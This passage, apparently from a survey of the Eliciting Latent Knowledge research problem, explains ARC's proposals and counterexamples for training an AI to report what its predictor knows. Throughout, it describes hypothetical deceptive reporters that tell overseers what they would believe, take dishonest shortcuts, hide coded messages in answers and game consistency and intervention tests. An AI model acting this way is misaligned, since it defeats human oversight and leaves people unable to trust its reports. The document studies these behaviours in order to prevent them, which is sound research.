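The breaker replies that gradient descent may find knowledge with less computation than any process of explanation would need. Gradient descent keeps any parameter change that improves the forecasts, whereas in science people have to be able to follow the change, so there is no obvious reason why both should need the same computation to reach the same knowledge. The report compares a future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does. The second model could easily take far more computation to train. A solution to ELK is allowed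 only a little more computation than the vault would have needed anyway, so the assistants reach that limit while the predictor still has knowledge that people lack. The bad reporter is then one that reasons as well as it can with the best concepts people could acquire within the limit.

*My research methodology* explains why splitting up the work might not help. An AI may arrive at its model of physics by comparing a huge number of candidates against a huge amount of video. The trained network can't store all the steps of that search because they are too numerous and complicated, so no assistant can explain them to a person. If people use the resulting model anyway, a plan that tampers with the camera can fool them again.

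This counterexample depends heavily on the limit on cost. A developer willing to spend a hundred times as much might escape it. Christiano and colleagues say only that the counterexample looks plausible on its face. A builder could still refute it by showing that groups of people with assistants can learn, at a similar cost, anything gradient descent can learn, but the authors don't see how to argue for this.

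### Adopting the best predictive model

If gradient descent is good at finding models, people could use it to find one and then adopt that model as their own. This is roughly the idea of imitative generalization, which Beth Barnes explains in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* using photographs of dogs as an example.

The people in her example know what dogs are but can't name the breeds. They have a labelled set of photographs, $D$, in which every husky is standing on snow, and they want labels for a second set in which some huskies stand on grass. A network trained on $D$ may learn to label a picture "husky" whenever its lower half has many white pixels. That rule fits $D$ as well as the right one. A person would find it absurd, and imitative generalization is an attempt to use that judgment.

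Instead of training a network to label photographs directly, the method searches for a set of instructions $z$ that a person could follow, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf". It looks for the instructions that maximize

$$\log P_H(z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P_H(y \mid x, z).$$

Here $P_H(z)$ is how plausible a person finds the instructions before seeing any data, and $P_H(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability that a person who follows them would give photograph $x$ the label $y$. Nobody could judge every candidate by hand, so two models learn to imitate these human judgments. People then use the highest-scoring instructions to label photographs from the second set, and a final model learns from their labels. Each model imitates people only on the kind of example it was trained on, because people generalize from snow to grass themselves.

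Suppose a person gives the wolf-like description a probability of one in a hundred and the white-pixel rule one in a million (these numbers are invented). If both fit $D$ equally well, the description wins by $\log 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$. The white-pixel rule could win only by predicting the labels better by more than that difference.

Barnes describes the method as more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and the main difficulty is choosing $z$. Written instructions containing everything a vision network knows would be enormously long, and some of that knowledge may be impossible to put into words. Another option is to let $z$ be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "neuron 327 responds to dog ears". But a false note, such as one labeling the snow detector "husky", can fit the data $D$ as well as a true one. The hope is that people would notice that ears, tail and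 fur contribute nothing to this "husky" signal and judge the note implausible.

In the vault example, the search would try changes to the human Bayes net and keep the one that lets people predict the video best. Christiano and colleagues again assume that all the technical difficulties are solved. People would then have the best model the available compute could find, which might include facts about transistors that no scientist could have discovered with the same amount of compute. They would use this model to operate the vault and label what happened, and the reporter that relied on ordinary science would get some of the labeled scenes wrong.

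The breaker replies that the best model for predicting video may contain no node for "diamond". The search was supposed to keep familiar concepts while adding to what people know, but the score doesn't require this. Suppose the winning model tracks atoms and already forecasts the video as well as possible. A statement about which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond might have a prior probability of one in a thousand. Adding it incurs a penalty of $\log 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$ and doesn't improve the forecasts, so the search leaves it out. A node might also keep the name "diamond" while its meaning changes, which is worse if nobody notices.

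*My research methodology* works through an earlier version of this story, which gives an example of the game. Christiano first imagined an AI that simulates the whole world atom by atom. He then noticed that this is impossible, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world it has to simulate. That saved the method only briefly, because the AI could reason about most things in a rough, high-level way and still use concepts that are simpler than ours and foreign to us, which brings back the same problem.

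People who held such a model could study it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens handing us the code of the simulation we live in, along with the program that renders it as video. Finding the code ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years. Matching its parts to tables and people might take only a few, because the right match could be obvious once someone saw it. But the authors want to explain how people would recognize the right match in any model, and they can't. If people instead train a reporter on labels for the cases they are sure of, they face the original problem again and may get a human simulator. So the authors turned from labels to penalties on the reporter's structure.

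### When the concepts do not line up

An ontology is the set of things a model represents the world as being made of. In an ontology mismatch, the predictor's internal concepts do not correspond neatly to human ones. Christiano and colleagues call the task of finding the correspondence "ontology identification".

In the standard example, people think about solid objects and flowing liquids, while the AI represents the world as atoms and empty space. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes this mismatch as useful for making up examples but unlikely in practice. The report suggests that it would be an unusually easy case if it did happen, because scientists are good at tracing how small things make up large ones.

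The AI could also reason at a higher level of abstraction than people do. It might make long-range forecasts from principles about how ideas spread through societies, without representing what any individual believes or wants. One could derive facts about individuals from those principles, but learning to predict what individuals would say might be easier.

The authors worry most about a mess of concepts that are neither higher-level nor lower-level than human ones. They point to large language models, which in 2021 contained some structures that researchers could recognize and a great deal that they couldn't. The authors consider it plausible that these models mostly use familiar concepts and that researchers only need to look harder, but they suspect that people who are confident of this lack imagination.

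The right answer can still be clear despite a mismatch. An AI that describes the world as constantly changing fields may have no concept of a lasting chair, but the fields still determine whether somebody has just swapped the chair for an identical one.

Ontology identification covers only predictors that have a model of the world and draw conclusions from it. Gradient descent might also produce a predictor that pursues its own goals, or one that trains smaller models inside itself while it runs. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls these cases learned optimization. If a predictor trains an inner model to simulate the objects in a room, that inner model can have latent knowledge too, and the reporter would have to solve a small ELK problem to extract it. The reporter might instead learn to train an inner human simulator, since that also fits the labels.

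Christiano came to ontology identification while thinking about the more alarming case, in which gradient descent produces a capable agent with its own aims. He hoped to use imitative generalization to learn what the agent knows without building the agent, and the missing diamond node was the most obvious obstacle. The authors don't think the two problems can be cleanly separated, and they distrust research that assumes one is solved in order to study the other. They did not know whether ontology identification was 50% or 5% of what remained.

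### Do capable learners end up with human concepts?

The breaker's last move works only if the predictor has no usable concept of a diamond. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, such predictors should be rare. The hypothesis is that most of the detail in a physical system has no effect far away, and the rest fits into a short summary. Many kinds of learner should find roughly the same summaries, and human concepts are mostly such summaries. If this is right, the direct translator may need little more than a list matching human words to parts of the predictor.

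John Wentworth applied the idea to the vault in *What does the natural abstraction framework say about ELK*. A diamond looks much the same in every frame, and a tiny flaw visible in one frame should appear in the others. Inside the predictor, "the diamond" would be this shared information. If a screen then shows a simulated diamond without the flaw, the later frames share information with each other but not with the earlier ones, so the predictor should represent two diamonds where a person sees one.

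Wentworth acknowledged two gaps. The mathematics gave a single summary that mixed together the diamond, the wall and the lighting, and he did not yet know how to separate them. An efficient predictor might also never model what happens behind the screen, since it only has to predict what the screen shows. He suggested using the predictor's knowledge of how objects move to simulate how the scene unfolds.

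Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when a translation must exist. Two agents, Alice and Bob, give the same probabilities to a pair of observations $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable must account for everything that links the observations, so that they are independent once its value is known. Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, exactly when either observation alone determines hers. For example, the temperature of a gas can be read from a thermometer at either end, and once it is known, the molecules at one end reveal nothing more about those at the other.

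To prove this, we first assume that each observation determines Alice's variable. Her variable is then part of what $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common, all of which must pass through Bob's variable, so Bob's variable determines hers. Conversely, Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his variable. Alice's guarantee must hold for both choices, so each observation must determine her variable.

The theorem also holds approximately, which makes it useful for real concepts but weakens it for ELK. In the small Bayes net from earlier, one theft in a thousand involves a photograph over the lens. After seeing the footage, a viewer has on average only about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty left about the diamond, compared with one bit for a coin toss. By that measure the footage almost determines whether the diamond is there, so Bob's variable could be the footage itself and the approximate guarantee would hold,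 even though nobody could detect a hidden theft from it. The average error is small because hidden thefts are rare, but a search over plans selects for them. The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to agree on the probabilities of the observations, whereas the vault's predictor is useful because it forecasts some of them better than people can.

Experiments can at least show how far concepts converge in practice. Wentworth and Lorell argue that convergence is already largely the norm. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognize, and researchers can often merge parts of separately trained networks. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that more capable models converge on a shared representation of the world. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes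 the evidence for convergence between models, and even between models and the human brain, as overwhelming, but adds that there is no consensus on what they converge to.

Part of that evidence came from a flaw in the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making networks deeper or wider can by itself raise their similarity scores. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but models still tended to match on which items are neighbours. For example, two models might both represent a husky as most similar to a malamute but differ on how similar the two are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction itself can remove the overall convergence because of how it handles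 the best match across a network's layers, so they regard the question as open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures that still showed convergence after the correction differ from the others in what they compare, as well as in scale.

Models could agree with each other and still differ from people, which matters more for ELK. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the properties that people and language models associate with abstract concepts. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings and inner states than people did. Their answers were much more like those of other companies' models than like human answers, and larger models did not close the gap.

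Puzzle studies show something similar. ConceptARC is a set of coloured-grid puzzles, each built around a simple concept such as sameness or order. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) examined the rules that people and models gave for their solutions, as well as whether the solutions were right. People used the intended concept considerably more often than models did. The models' rules often referred to individual cells, rows and columns where people talked about objects. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) found some shared structure in how newer reasoning models represent the puzzles, but this structure reflected the operations needed to solve a puzzle more than the concept behind it.

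These results count against the idea that capable models automatically think as people do, but they are only weak evidence about diamonds. Feelings and grid puzzles are harder tests than a solid object that stays in one place, and representing such an object would help a predictor trained on video of a vault. None of these studies tested whether a model distinguishes a diamond from a convincing picture of one. Even if a model had a clean "diamond" node, training could still find the human simulator, because it fits the same labels as a reporter that uses the node. The theorem that Friedl and colleagues later proved assumes that the model and people share concepts.

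## Attempts to penalise the wrong reporter (December 2021 to 2022)

However good the labels are, some bad reporter may match them as well as the direct translator does. Christiano and colleagues concluded that the training method would have to take into account how a reporter computes its answers, as well as what it answers. A regularizer can do this. Training then minimizes

$$J(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{QA}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta),$$

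where $\theta$ now stands for the reporter's parameters, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{QA}}$ is its question-answering loss, $R$ is the regularizer, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts.

If every label is correct, the translator and the human simulator have the same question-answering loss, so the one with the smaller $R$ has the lower total loss, however small $\lambda$ is. If some labels are wrong, the translator's question-answering loss is higher, and its penalty has to be low enough to offset the difference. In the earlier example, glare made ten labels in a thousand wrong. If each mismatch adds one point of loss, the translator's average loss is 0.01 higher than the simulator's. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the value in the authors' pseudocode, the translator's $R$ has to be lower by more than 0.1.

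*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* sets the wrong labels aside and looks for an $R$ that is reliably smaller for the translator. It tests this approach against the strongest simulator from the earlier rounds, which uses the best concepts that people and their AI assistants could acquire on the available budget.

### A penalty on complexity

A penalty on complexity, such as the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters, should favour the translator over the simulator. The simulator has to contain the whole human model, while the translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor.

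Developers could widen the gap by training a reporter to answer a single question, such as where the diamonds are. A translator for that question needs very few rules, while a simulator still needs the whole human model, since people draw on all of it to interpret the footage. Even one trustworthy narrow reporter would help, because developers could then train a general reporter to agree with it.

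The breaker's counterexample is a very large predictor, because the translator's rules can get longer as the predictor grows. Suppose someone asks how many people are in the room. If the predictor represents solid objects, the rule for answering is short. If it represents molecules, the rule has to specify which arrangements of molecules make up a person, and the rule is longer still for atoms and then fields. At some point it is longer than the entire human model.

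Christiano and colleagues admit that this ladder of physical descriptions is unrealistic and can't go on forever, since the physical world has limited complexity. They think other mismatches could have the same effect, and that the translation might already be complicated for the neural networks of 2021. One could also object that the simulator grows too, because a bigger budget provides better AI assistants and so a richer human model. The counterexample then still works only if the assistants' explanations fall further and further behind what gradient descent finds. The attempts to improve the labels had already failed under the same assumption.

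ARC makes the comparison exact with a Game of Life example, in which people know each kind of object only by its size and behaviour, such as size five and drifting diagonally. The simulator needs a short list of these facts and how often each kind of object emerges from a collision, whereas the translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object.

Now suppose the objects are much larger, with a million cells each. The human list hardly changes, since "size five" just becomes "size one million", but the translator has to store a million-cell pattern for every kind of object. The authors argue that the stored patterns grow in proportion to the number of cells, while the description of how objects behave grows more slowly. For large enough objects, the translator is therefore the more complex of the two.

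### A penalty on computation time

The simulator has to repeat a person's inference to answer even one question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. This suggests penalising the time a reporter takes to answer.

Large predictors are a problem here too. If the predictor's net has $10^{13}$ nodes and the answer depends on a large share of them, just reading those nodes takes a lot of computation, however little the translator does with each. In the Game of Life, the translator has to look at every cell in a pattern to check whether it is present, while the simulator works from the totals that people see. If the simulator's running time were fixed, it would be faster than the translator for a large enough predictor.

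But the simulator may also need more time. To match labels from people who devised clever attacks on the camera, it has to search through the ideas those people might have had. A more capable predictor detects more of these attacks, and the translator can reuse the predictor's inference while the simulator has to start from scratch. So the translator's advantage could also grow as the predictor improves.

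The breaker replies that the training scenes may not be hard enough for this to matter. Problems that nobody can solve by inference, such as encrypted messages, give the translator no advantage, because the predictor can't solve them either. The training data would need scenes that the predictor has worked out but that are slow to work out with human concepts. Translation would also have to save more time than any other change to the simulator.

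This penalty can't be too strong. If speed counts for almost everything, the reporter that scores best is a table of memorized answers, which is useless for new scenes. Preventing this also requires a penalty on complexity. That penalty may again fall more heavily on the translator. In practice, the authors would combine the two penalties and vary the balance between them.

### A penalty on reading the end of the forecast

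The predictor computes its forecast of the video last. A reporter that reads the video therefore needs all of the predictor's computation, whereas one that reads the diamond's location may need much less of it. The regularizer adds a penalty for all the computation the predictor needed to produce the activations that the reporter reads, and for the reporter's own computation. Without the second part, the reporter could read only the inputs, which the predictor doesn't have to compute, and redo the predictor's computation itself without penalty.

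Suppose the predictor simulates a robbery in 1,000 steps. At step 100 the robber takes the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera. At step 900 the screen rips, so the person who labels the scene knows about the theft. The translator can answer "no, the diamond is gone" after step 100, but the simulator can't determine whether a person will notice until step 900.

When each further step takes a lot of computation, though, a reporter can avoid much of it by stopping as soon as anything settles the answer. An honest reporter would answer "yes" once it had established that the diamond was safe, but a bad reporter could do so once it had established that *either* the diamond was safe *or* people would believe it was. The second condition is easier to meet, so the bad reporter can sometimes stop earlier.

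Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who first tampers with the camera so that nobody will ever detect a theft, then steals the diamond only if he can do it unnoticed. Say he tampers at step 50 and decides at step 100. At step 50, he may or may not go on to take the diamond, but it is already certain that nobody will think he did, so the bad reporter immediately answers that the diamond is safe. If answering early in this way ever saves time on the training scenes without producing a wrong label, training can lead to a reporter that does it.

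Unlike the original simulator, this bad reporter still tries to work out what really happened and only adds a dishonest shortcut. The authors later tried to use this difference.

### A penalty on fitting too many predictors

A translator is specific to one predictor. To tell whether a diamond is in the room, it might check whether nodes 38 and 187 have the same value, which would give nonsense in a predictor that uses those nodes for something else. The simulator only has to find the video, so it would work with almost any predictor that represents video in the same way.

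The authors therefore proposed penalizing a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. Nobody can count these predictors, so the pseudocode estimates how easy it is to find another one. Let $\phi$ be a predictor's parameters and define

$$L(\phi) = C(\phi,\theta) + \lVert\phi\rVert^2,$$

where $C$ measures how implausible people find the reporter's answers when it is attached to that predictor, and $\lVert\phi\rVert^2$ measures the predictor's complexity. Starting from the real predictor $\phi_0$, gradient descent looks for an alternative $\phi'$ with a lower $L$. The penalty is

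$$R(\theta) = L(\phi_0) - L(\phi') + \lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that $L(\phi_0)$ is 1,000 for either reporter. The simulator has a complexity of 50, and it gives plausible answers with an alternative predictor that scores only 200. Its penalty is $1{,}000 - 200 + 50 = 850$. The translator has a complexity of 300, but its rules refer to so many details of the real predictor that the best alternative still scores 900. Its penalty is $1{,}000 - 900 + 300 = 400$, which is lower than the simulator's even though the translator is six times as complex. The translator's parameters describe the reporter and also contain a great deal of information about the predictor.

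This works only if the plausibility check is demanding. An alternative predictor that is certain nothing interesting will ever happen could give plausible-looking answers with either reporter. The proposal is therefore to check conditional probabilities as well, such as how likely the diamond is to be in its place one minute if it was there the minute before.

The breaker can have the simulator store a description of the real predictor. Before each answer, the simulator checks a randomly chosen part of the predictor against this description and gives nonsense if they don't match. This reporter works with only one predictor, and the check takes hardly any time. The description takes a lot of storage if the predictor is complicated, but little if it is simple.

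Suppose the real predictor's score is 10 instead of 1,000. A simulator with a complexity of 50 that also memorizes the predictor then has a penalty of roughly 60, while the translator's is still at least 300. Even an ordinary simulator's penalty is at most 60, because excluding alternatives can lower the penalty by no more than 10 when the predictor scores 10.

A predictor can be this simple and still be huge. In the Game of Life, three short rules govern every cell. Applied to a grid of a million by a million cells for a thousand steps, they define a net with $10^{15}$ nodes. The net is easy to describe because the same rules apply everywhere, but it takes a long time to read, so the penalties on complexity and time can fail along with this one. A predictor that models the world as atoms obeying a few physical laws would have the same property.

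A real predictor also has to represent the initial state of the world. Its expectation that there are people in the room, for example, includes everything it has learned about human psychology, so the predictor as a whole may not be simple. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this saves the method, because the simulator's model of people describes that part of the predictor just as well as the translator does. They did not consider the question fully settled.

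### A penalty on answers that do not fit together

The simulator gives the most convincing answer it can for each scene separately. People might catch it by comparing its answers across scenes. If two scenes have nearly the same actions and footage, and the reporter mentions tampering only where it is obvious, the reporter may be describing what people can see.

The appendix to the ARC report describes a subtler test. In one set of scenes, the vault stops the robber 1% of the time, and 1% of the time it tampers with the camera so that the theft doesn't show. The actions sometimes include a harmless-looking pattern $X$, such as reading one memory location repeatedly, which helps corrupt the camera. After $X$, the predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49%. People can notice $X$, but they don't understand what it does and still put the chance at 1%.

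The predictor gives the diamond about a 50% chance of looking safe after $X$. When the diamond looks safe, the simulator imitates a person, who would consider a successful defence and tampering equally likely explanations. It therefore assigns each a probability of about 25%.

| After $X$ | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Chance that the vault stops the robber | 1% | 25% |
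| Chance of both | about 0.5% | 0.5% or less |
| Chance of both if they were independent | about 0.5% | about 6% |

The translator treats the two events as independent, but the simulator's answers make them nearly mutually exclusive, because once one event explains the footage, a person has no reason to suspect the other. This pattern comes from reasoning backwards from the footage with the wrong model, and a regularizer could penalize it.

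A bad reporter might learn to remove the pattern. It could start from the simulator's answers, look for properties like $X$ that would give it away, and shift its answers to cancel the correlation. To do this, it has to know which way the human model is wrong about $X$. If the only way to find out is to run the whole predictor many times, cheating takes more computation than translating.

The breaker suggests using a model of intermediate size, which takes less computation. If the human net has size $N$, the intermediate model might have size $2N$ and the predictor $10^{12}N$. If the computation needed to run a model is proportional to its size, a thousand runs of the intermediate model take about two billionths of the computation of one run of the predictor. The reporter can use the intermediate model to find many of the mistakes people make. The reporter could even look more consistent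 than the translator, since it can adjust the correlations beyond what is needed to look innocent.

The authors suspected that there is always some way to cheat. Otherwise, consistency alone would establish the truth, but people usually also need a preference for simple explanations that have worked before.

A result in complexity theory gives some reason for hope. It shows that someone who questions two witnesses in separate rooms can verify far more than someone who questions only one, because each witness has to give answers that fit the other's without knowing what the other was asked. Similarly, a reporter that answers about one scene can't tell which of exponentially many other scenes people will compare it with. Answering honestly might then be the way to stay consistent that takes the least computation.

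### Which counterexamples looked weak

Christiano and colleagues were least confident in their counterexamples to the penalties on time and inconsistency. They wrote that the counterexample to the time penalty "offers much more hope" than the earlier ones, and they could not rule out a clever set of training scenes that gave the translator a large enough advantage. They called their argument about consistency far from watertight. The two penalties also support each other, because difficult consistency checks can slow the simulator's inference.

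They had first thought that the core of the problem was finding any loss that prefers the translator. After working through these penalties, they believed that several dealt with the simplest version of the counterexample, and they were no longer sure whether any fundamental difficulty remained or just many technical ones. They based this judgment on arguments on paper, and none of the penalties had won the game.

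They also saw a use for partial success. The penalties might fail to make honesty the best strategy but still make direct translation a useful part of the best strategy, as in the reporter that looks for the truth and adds a dishonest shortcut. Developers might then use imitative generalization to search for information that helps a person do well at the same penalized task. That information would include the translator and the shortcuts as separate pieces, so people could keep the translator and discard the rest. The authors considered it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that they could improve the penalties enough for typical bad reporters to have this form.

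Another idea was to describe a concept by a few known facts and let an optimizer fill in the rest. A person might say that diamond is rare, hard, sparkly and found in the earth's mantle, without knowing which arrangements of particles count as diamond. The optimizer would search the predictor for something that matches this description. The reporter itself could then be short even if the finished rule for diamonds was long, which would help in exactly the cases where the predictor is simple. The difficulty is setting up the search so that it doesn't return the simulator's concept of a diamond.

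The Alignment Research Center was most excited about its vaguest approach, which was to examine *why* a reporter's answers fit together. Suppose one neuron in the predictor represents "the diamond is in the room at ten minutes" and has a strong connection to another that represents "the diamond is in the room at eleven minutes". The translator's answers about the two times agree because of that connection, whereas the simulator's agree because it searched for a story in which they would. If a training method could identify such reasons, it could favour reporters whose consistency comes from the predictor. The center had no definition of a "reason", but the idea shaped its later work, including *Finding gliders in the game of life*.

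One proposal for protecting a powerful system at short notice was to train many reporters with different penalties and data, and to treat an action as dangerous if any of them reported tampering, so that only one would have to detect the problem. A reporter that raises an alarm where a person would not is more likely to be using the predictor's information than one that reassures everybody. The argument fails if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for differing from one another.

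### A contest for new ideas

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to take the builder's role and offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed nine features of a hard case, including a very large predictor with a short description and tampering that nobody could ever detect afterwards. A proposal won at least $5,000 if the breaker needed a further assumption to defeat it. The top prize was for an idea that ARC had not considered and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to defeat.

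The rules also reflected the shift in focus from answers to structure. The organisers suspected that better data would not be enough and that the loss would need a term that depended on the model's internals. They held a proposal to a higher standard if it penalised only behaviour. They thought such a proposal was most likely to work by making the loss too hard to game, probably with consistency checks or AI assistance.

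*ELK First Round Contest Winners*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), covered 30 proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000. ARC had received 197 proposals by the end of the contest, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

### More sensors and new experiments

Before the contest, David Dalrymple, Ramana Kumar, John Maxwell and others had suggested ways to detect tampering from outside the model, and some entrants returned to the idea. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes where such methods could fail.

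One suggestion was to install extra sensors that the predictor never has to forecast and show their readings to the people who label the scenes. The simulator can learn to predict these sensors too, perhaps by detecting them in the scene or by inferring their likely locations from the developers' habits. Even if it is unsure that a sensor exists, it can assume that one does and work out what a person would conclude from the reading.

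Another proposal was to have a second AI design an experiment that would expose tampering, such as by guiding a person through building an X-ray machine. But an AI that can design experiments can also design one that tampers with a normal vault and produces false evidence of earlier tampering. Developers might hope to tell the two cases apart by counting steps, expecting that exposing real tampering takes fewer steps than faking it.

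The counterexample is a world in which $10N + 100$ steps of tampering take $N$ steps to expose. After 200 steps of tampering, exposure takes ten steps, far fewer than the hundred or more it takes to tamper with an untouched vault. After 1,600 steps, exposure takes 150, so the heavily corrupted vault looks cleaner than an untouched one.

A third suggestion assumed that hidden tampering is similar to visible tampering. An AI that can make a camera show a diamond could presumably make it show something impossible by changing a few actions, and a person who saw the altered version would recognize the danger. The breaker describes an AI that first installs a device that will cut the AI's power unless its next 50,000 actions match a fingerprint fixed in advance. Changing any of those actions causes a shutdown, so there is no similar plan with visible tampering to compare it with.

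### Random answers and hidden codes

If a hidden theft and an ordinary scene produce identical footage, only the translator gives different answers about them. Several entrants therefore suggested rewarding answers that change with the predictor's state.

A bad reporter can get this reward by using the predictor's activations as random numbers. It uses them to pick a world that a person would consider possible given the footage, then answers as if that world were real. Its answers vary widely but have nothing to do with what happened. The best proposals of this kind received honorable mentions, since the counterexample needed no new assumption.

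Testing whether the reporter's answers were useful seemed better than testing whether they were varied. In the most common version, a second AI sees the answers and tries to reconstruct the predictor's activations, and the reporter is rewarded if the second AI succeeds. True answers should help the second AI, but random ones might not, even if they contain the information, because decoding them could take too much computation.

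The reporter could instead put a code in its answers. "The diamond is there" and "it's still there" mean the same thing, but the choice between them can carry one bit of information. The reporter can also send information through its answers to questions that people can't answer. With twenty such yes-or-no questions, it can send twenty bits, since nobody will notice if the answers are false. True answers could carry less information, because some of them are predictable.

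Entrants tried to close these channels by removing differences in wording and requiring consistent answers. A bad reporter would then have to encode its message in the choice of a whole possible world. For example, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggested that it could make up events on the far side of the moon that contradict nothing else. Developers can refuse to ask about the moon, but whenever tampering is possible, the footage also leaves many relevant facts open, including whether tampering took place, and the code may use that fact. ARC did not know whether such codes would always be easy enough to use. It considered this a substantial extra assumption, so it awarded prizes to proposals that could be defeated only by making it.

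Other entrants wanted to penalise a reporter if another model could use its activations to predict human behaviour. A simulator contains a model of people, so its activations should be easy to use in this way. The breaker's counterexample is a scrambled simulator that still works but can't be converted to any other use. If simulation is much simpler than translation, it may remain simpler even after scrambling.

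### Continuity and compression

Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, proposed that a reporter's answers should change only a little when the world changes only a little. For example, a robber might raise a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera, taking one second at first and halving the time with each attempt. Suppose the tenth attempt, at about two thousandths of a second, is the first to fit between two frames. The translator gives almost the same answers for attempts nine and ten. The simulator reports a theft in the first nine attempts, then suddenly reports that the diamond is safe.

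To use this, a training method has to measure how much the world has changed, most obviously by the distance between two sets of the predictor's activations. That works only if nearby activations represent similar worlds. A predictor might instead store a list of sentences, where inserting "not" barely changes the list but makes it describe a very different world. The translator's answers would then change abruptly, and the simulator's might change more smoothly. Training the predictor to use a more continuous representation may not help either, because small differences in the world itself can lead to large ones. For example, a slightly different push can send a ball to a very different place a few seconds later.

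Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, along with an anonymous entrant known as P, suggested compressing the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. The compressed state should be enough to answer many questions but not to reconstruct the footage. A reporter that can't reconstruct the footage would have trouble predicting what people would conclude from it.

However, the compressor can do the simulation itself, by working out what a person would believe about every question and storing only those beliefs. They take less space than any summary the translator could use, because they omit everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people. They also omit the footage, so the reporter passes the test while repeating every human mistake.

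The weakness of this counterexample is the amount of computation it requires. In its simplest form, the compressor has to consider every possible world to find the best code, and even a hundred yes-or-no questions have about $10^{30}$ combinations of answers. The Alignment Research Center concluded that the method makes things harder for a bad reporter, and that defeating the method requires the further assumption that an approximation needing much less computation exists. It expected the best compressor in practice to translate some things and imitate people on others.

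### Changing the predictor to test the reporter

Abram Demski proposed testing a reporter by intervening on the predictor. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a question and a different answer, such as "what if the diamond had been outside the room?"
2. Make the smallest change to the predictor's activations that causes the reporter to give that answer.
3. Recompute everything that depends on the changed activations.
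4. Ask the reporter other questions, and have people judge whether the new answers make sense together.

If the reporter is a translator, changing the diamond's location in the predictor's internal model should also change the predictions of what the camera shows and what the guard finds. This test would work best if each answer depended on a small, fixed set of activations. But a predictor might store facts as a list in the order it inferred them, so the diamond's location would not always be in the same activations.

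A bad reporter can also pass the test by using some part of the predictor as a signal. It simulates a person as long as the signal looks normal. If someone changes the signal, the reporter treats the change as a coded instruction, such as "pretend the diamond is outside", and simulates a person who answers on that assumption. Changing the signal takes fewer edits than moving a diamond in the predictor's picture of the world, so the procedure selects that change. The answers are then fully consistent with each other, but the procedure hasn't tested the predictor's picture.

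Several entrants tried to start with an honest reporter and keep it honest. For a simple enough predictor, the translator may be the simplest reporter. Developers could then make the predictor slightly more capable, adjust the reporter, and repeat, penalizing only the size of each adjustment. Many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because switching to dishonesty would take a bigger change.

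The counterexample again comes from the Game of Life. A predictor can reason about objects or about cells, and there may be no gradual path from one to the other. As it grows, a predictor might start using cells for a small part of its forecasts and average the results with those from its old method. The translator then needs a complete set of new rules for cells, even though cells still contribute little to the forecasts. Adding a human simulator for that part may be a smaller change. The resulting reporter would answer honestly or not depending on how the predictor happened to store the fact in question.

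Another proposal tried to make truthful descriptions useful to the predictor. The predictor would hand part of its work to a helper AI that reasons with the human model, and the reporter would translate between them. Inaccurate descriptions should then lead to useless results. But the reporter could describe an imaginary computer in the corner of the room, running a calculation that the predictor needs and whose output will decide what happens next. The helper would then work on that calculation with a false picture of the room.

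### The forecasts and the results

In December 2021, Christiano forecast about a 50% chance of a worst-case solution and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. His co-authors had different views, but as a group they were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

No entry made enough progress to win $50,000, and the largest prize was $20,000. ARC's researchers found some ideas, tricks and counterexamples that were new to them, and the quality of the entries surprised them. But most entries explored approaches the researchers had already considered, and they admitted that they had underestimated how similar the proposals would be. About 90% of the submissions fell into the main families of proposals, and ARC could describe a counterexample to each family.

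This is weaker evidence about whether a solution exists. Because the proposals were so similar, the 197 failures amount to far fewer independent attempts, all made within about two months. Some of the failures also depended on assumptions that nobody had shown to be realistic, such as an efficient hidden code or an efficient way to compress human beliefs. An optimist could infer that the breaker was running out of easy counterexamples. But the breaker needs only one possible world in which a proposal fails, and nobody had found a penalty that ruled out all such worlds.

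ARC later turned to studying the reasons behind a model's predictions, and said that formalizing the presumption of independence was central to its approach. This shift did not produce a training method that wins the game.

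## Flagging predictions made for unusual reasons (2022 to 2026)

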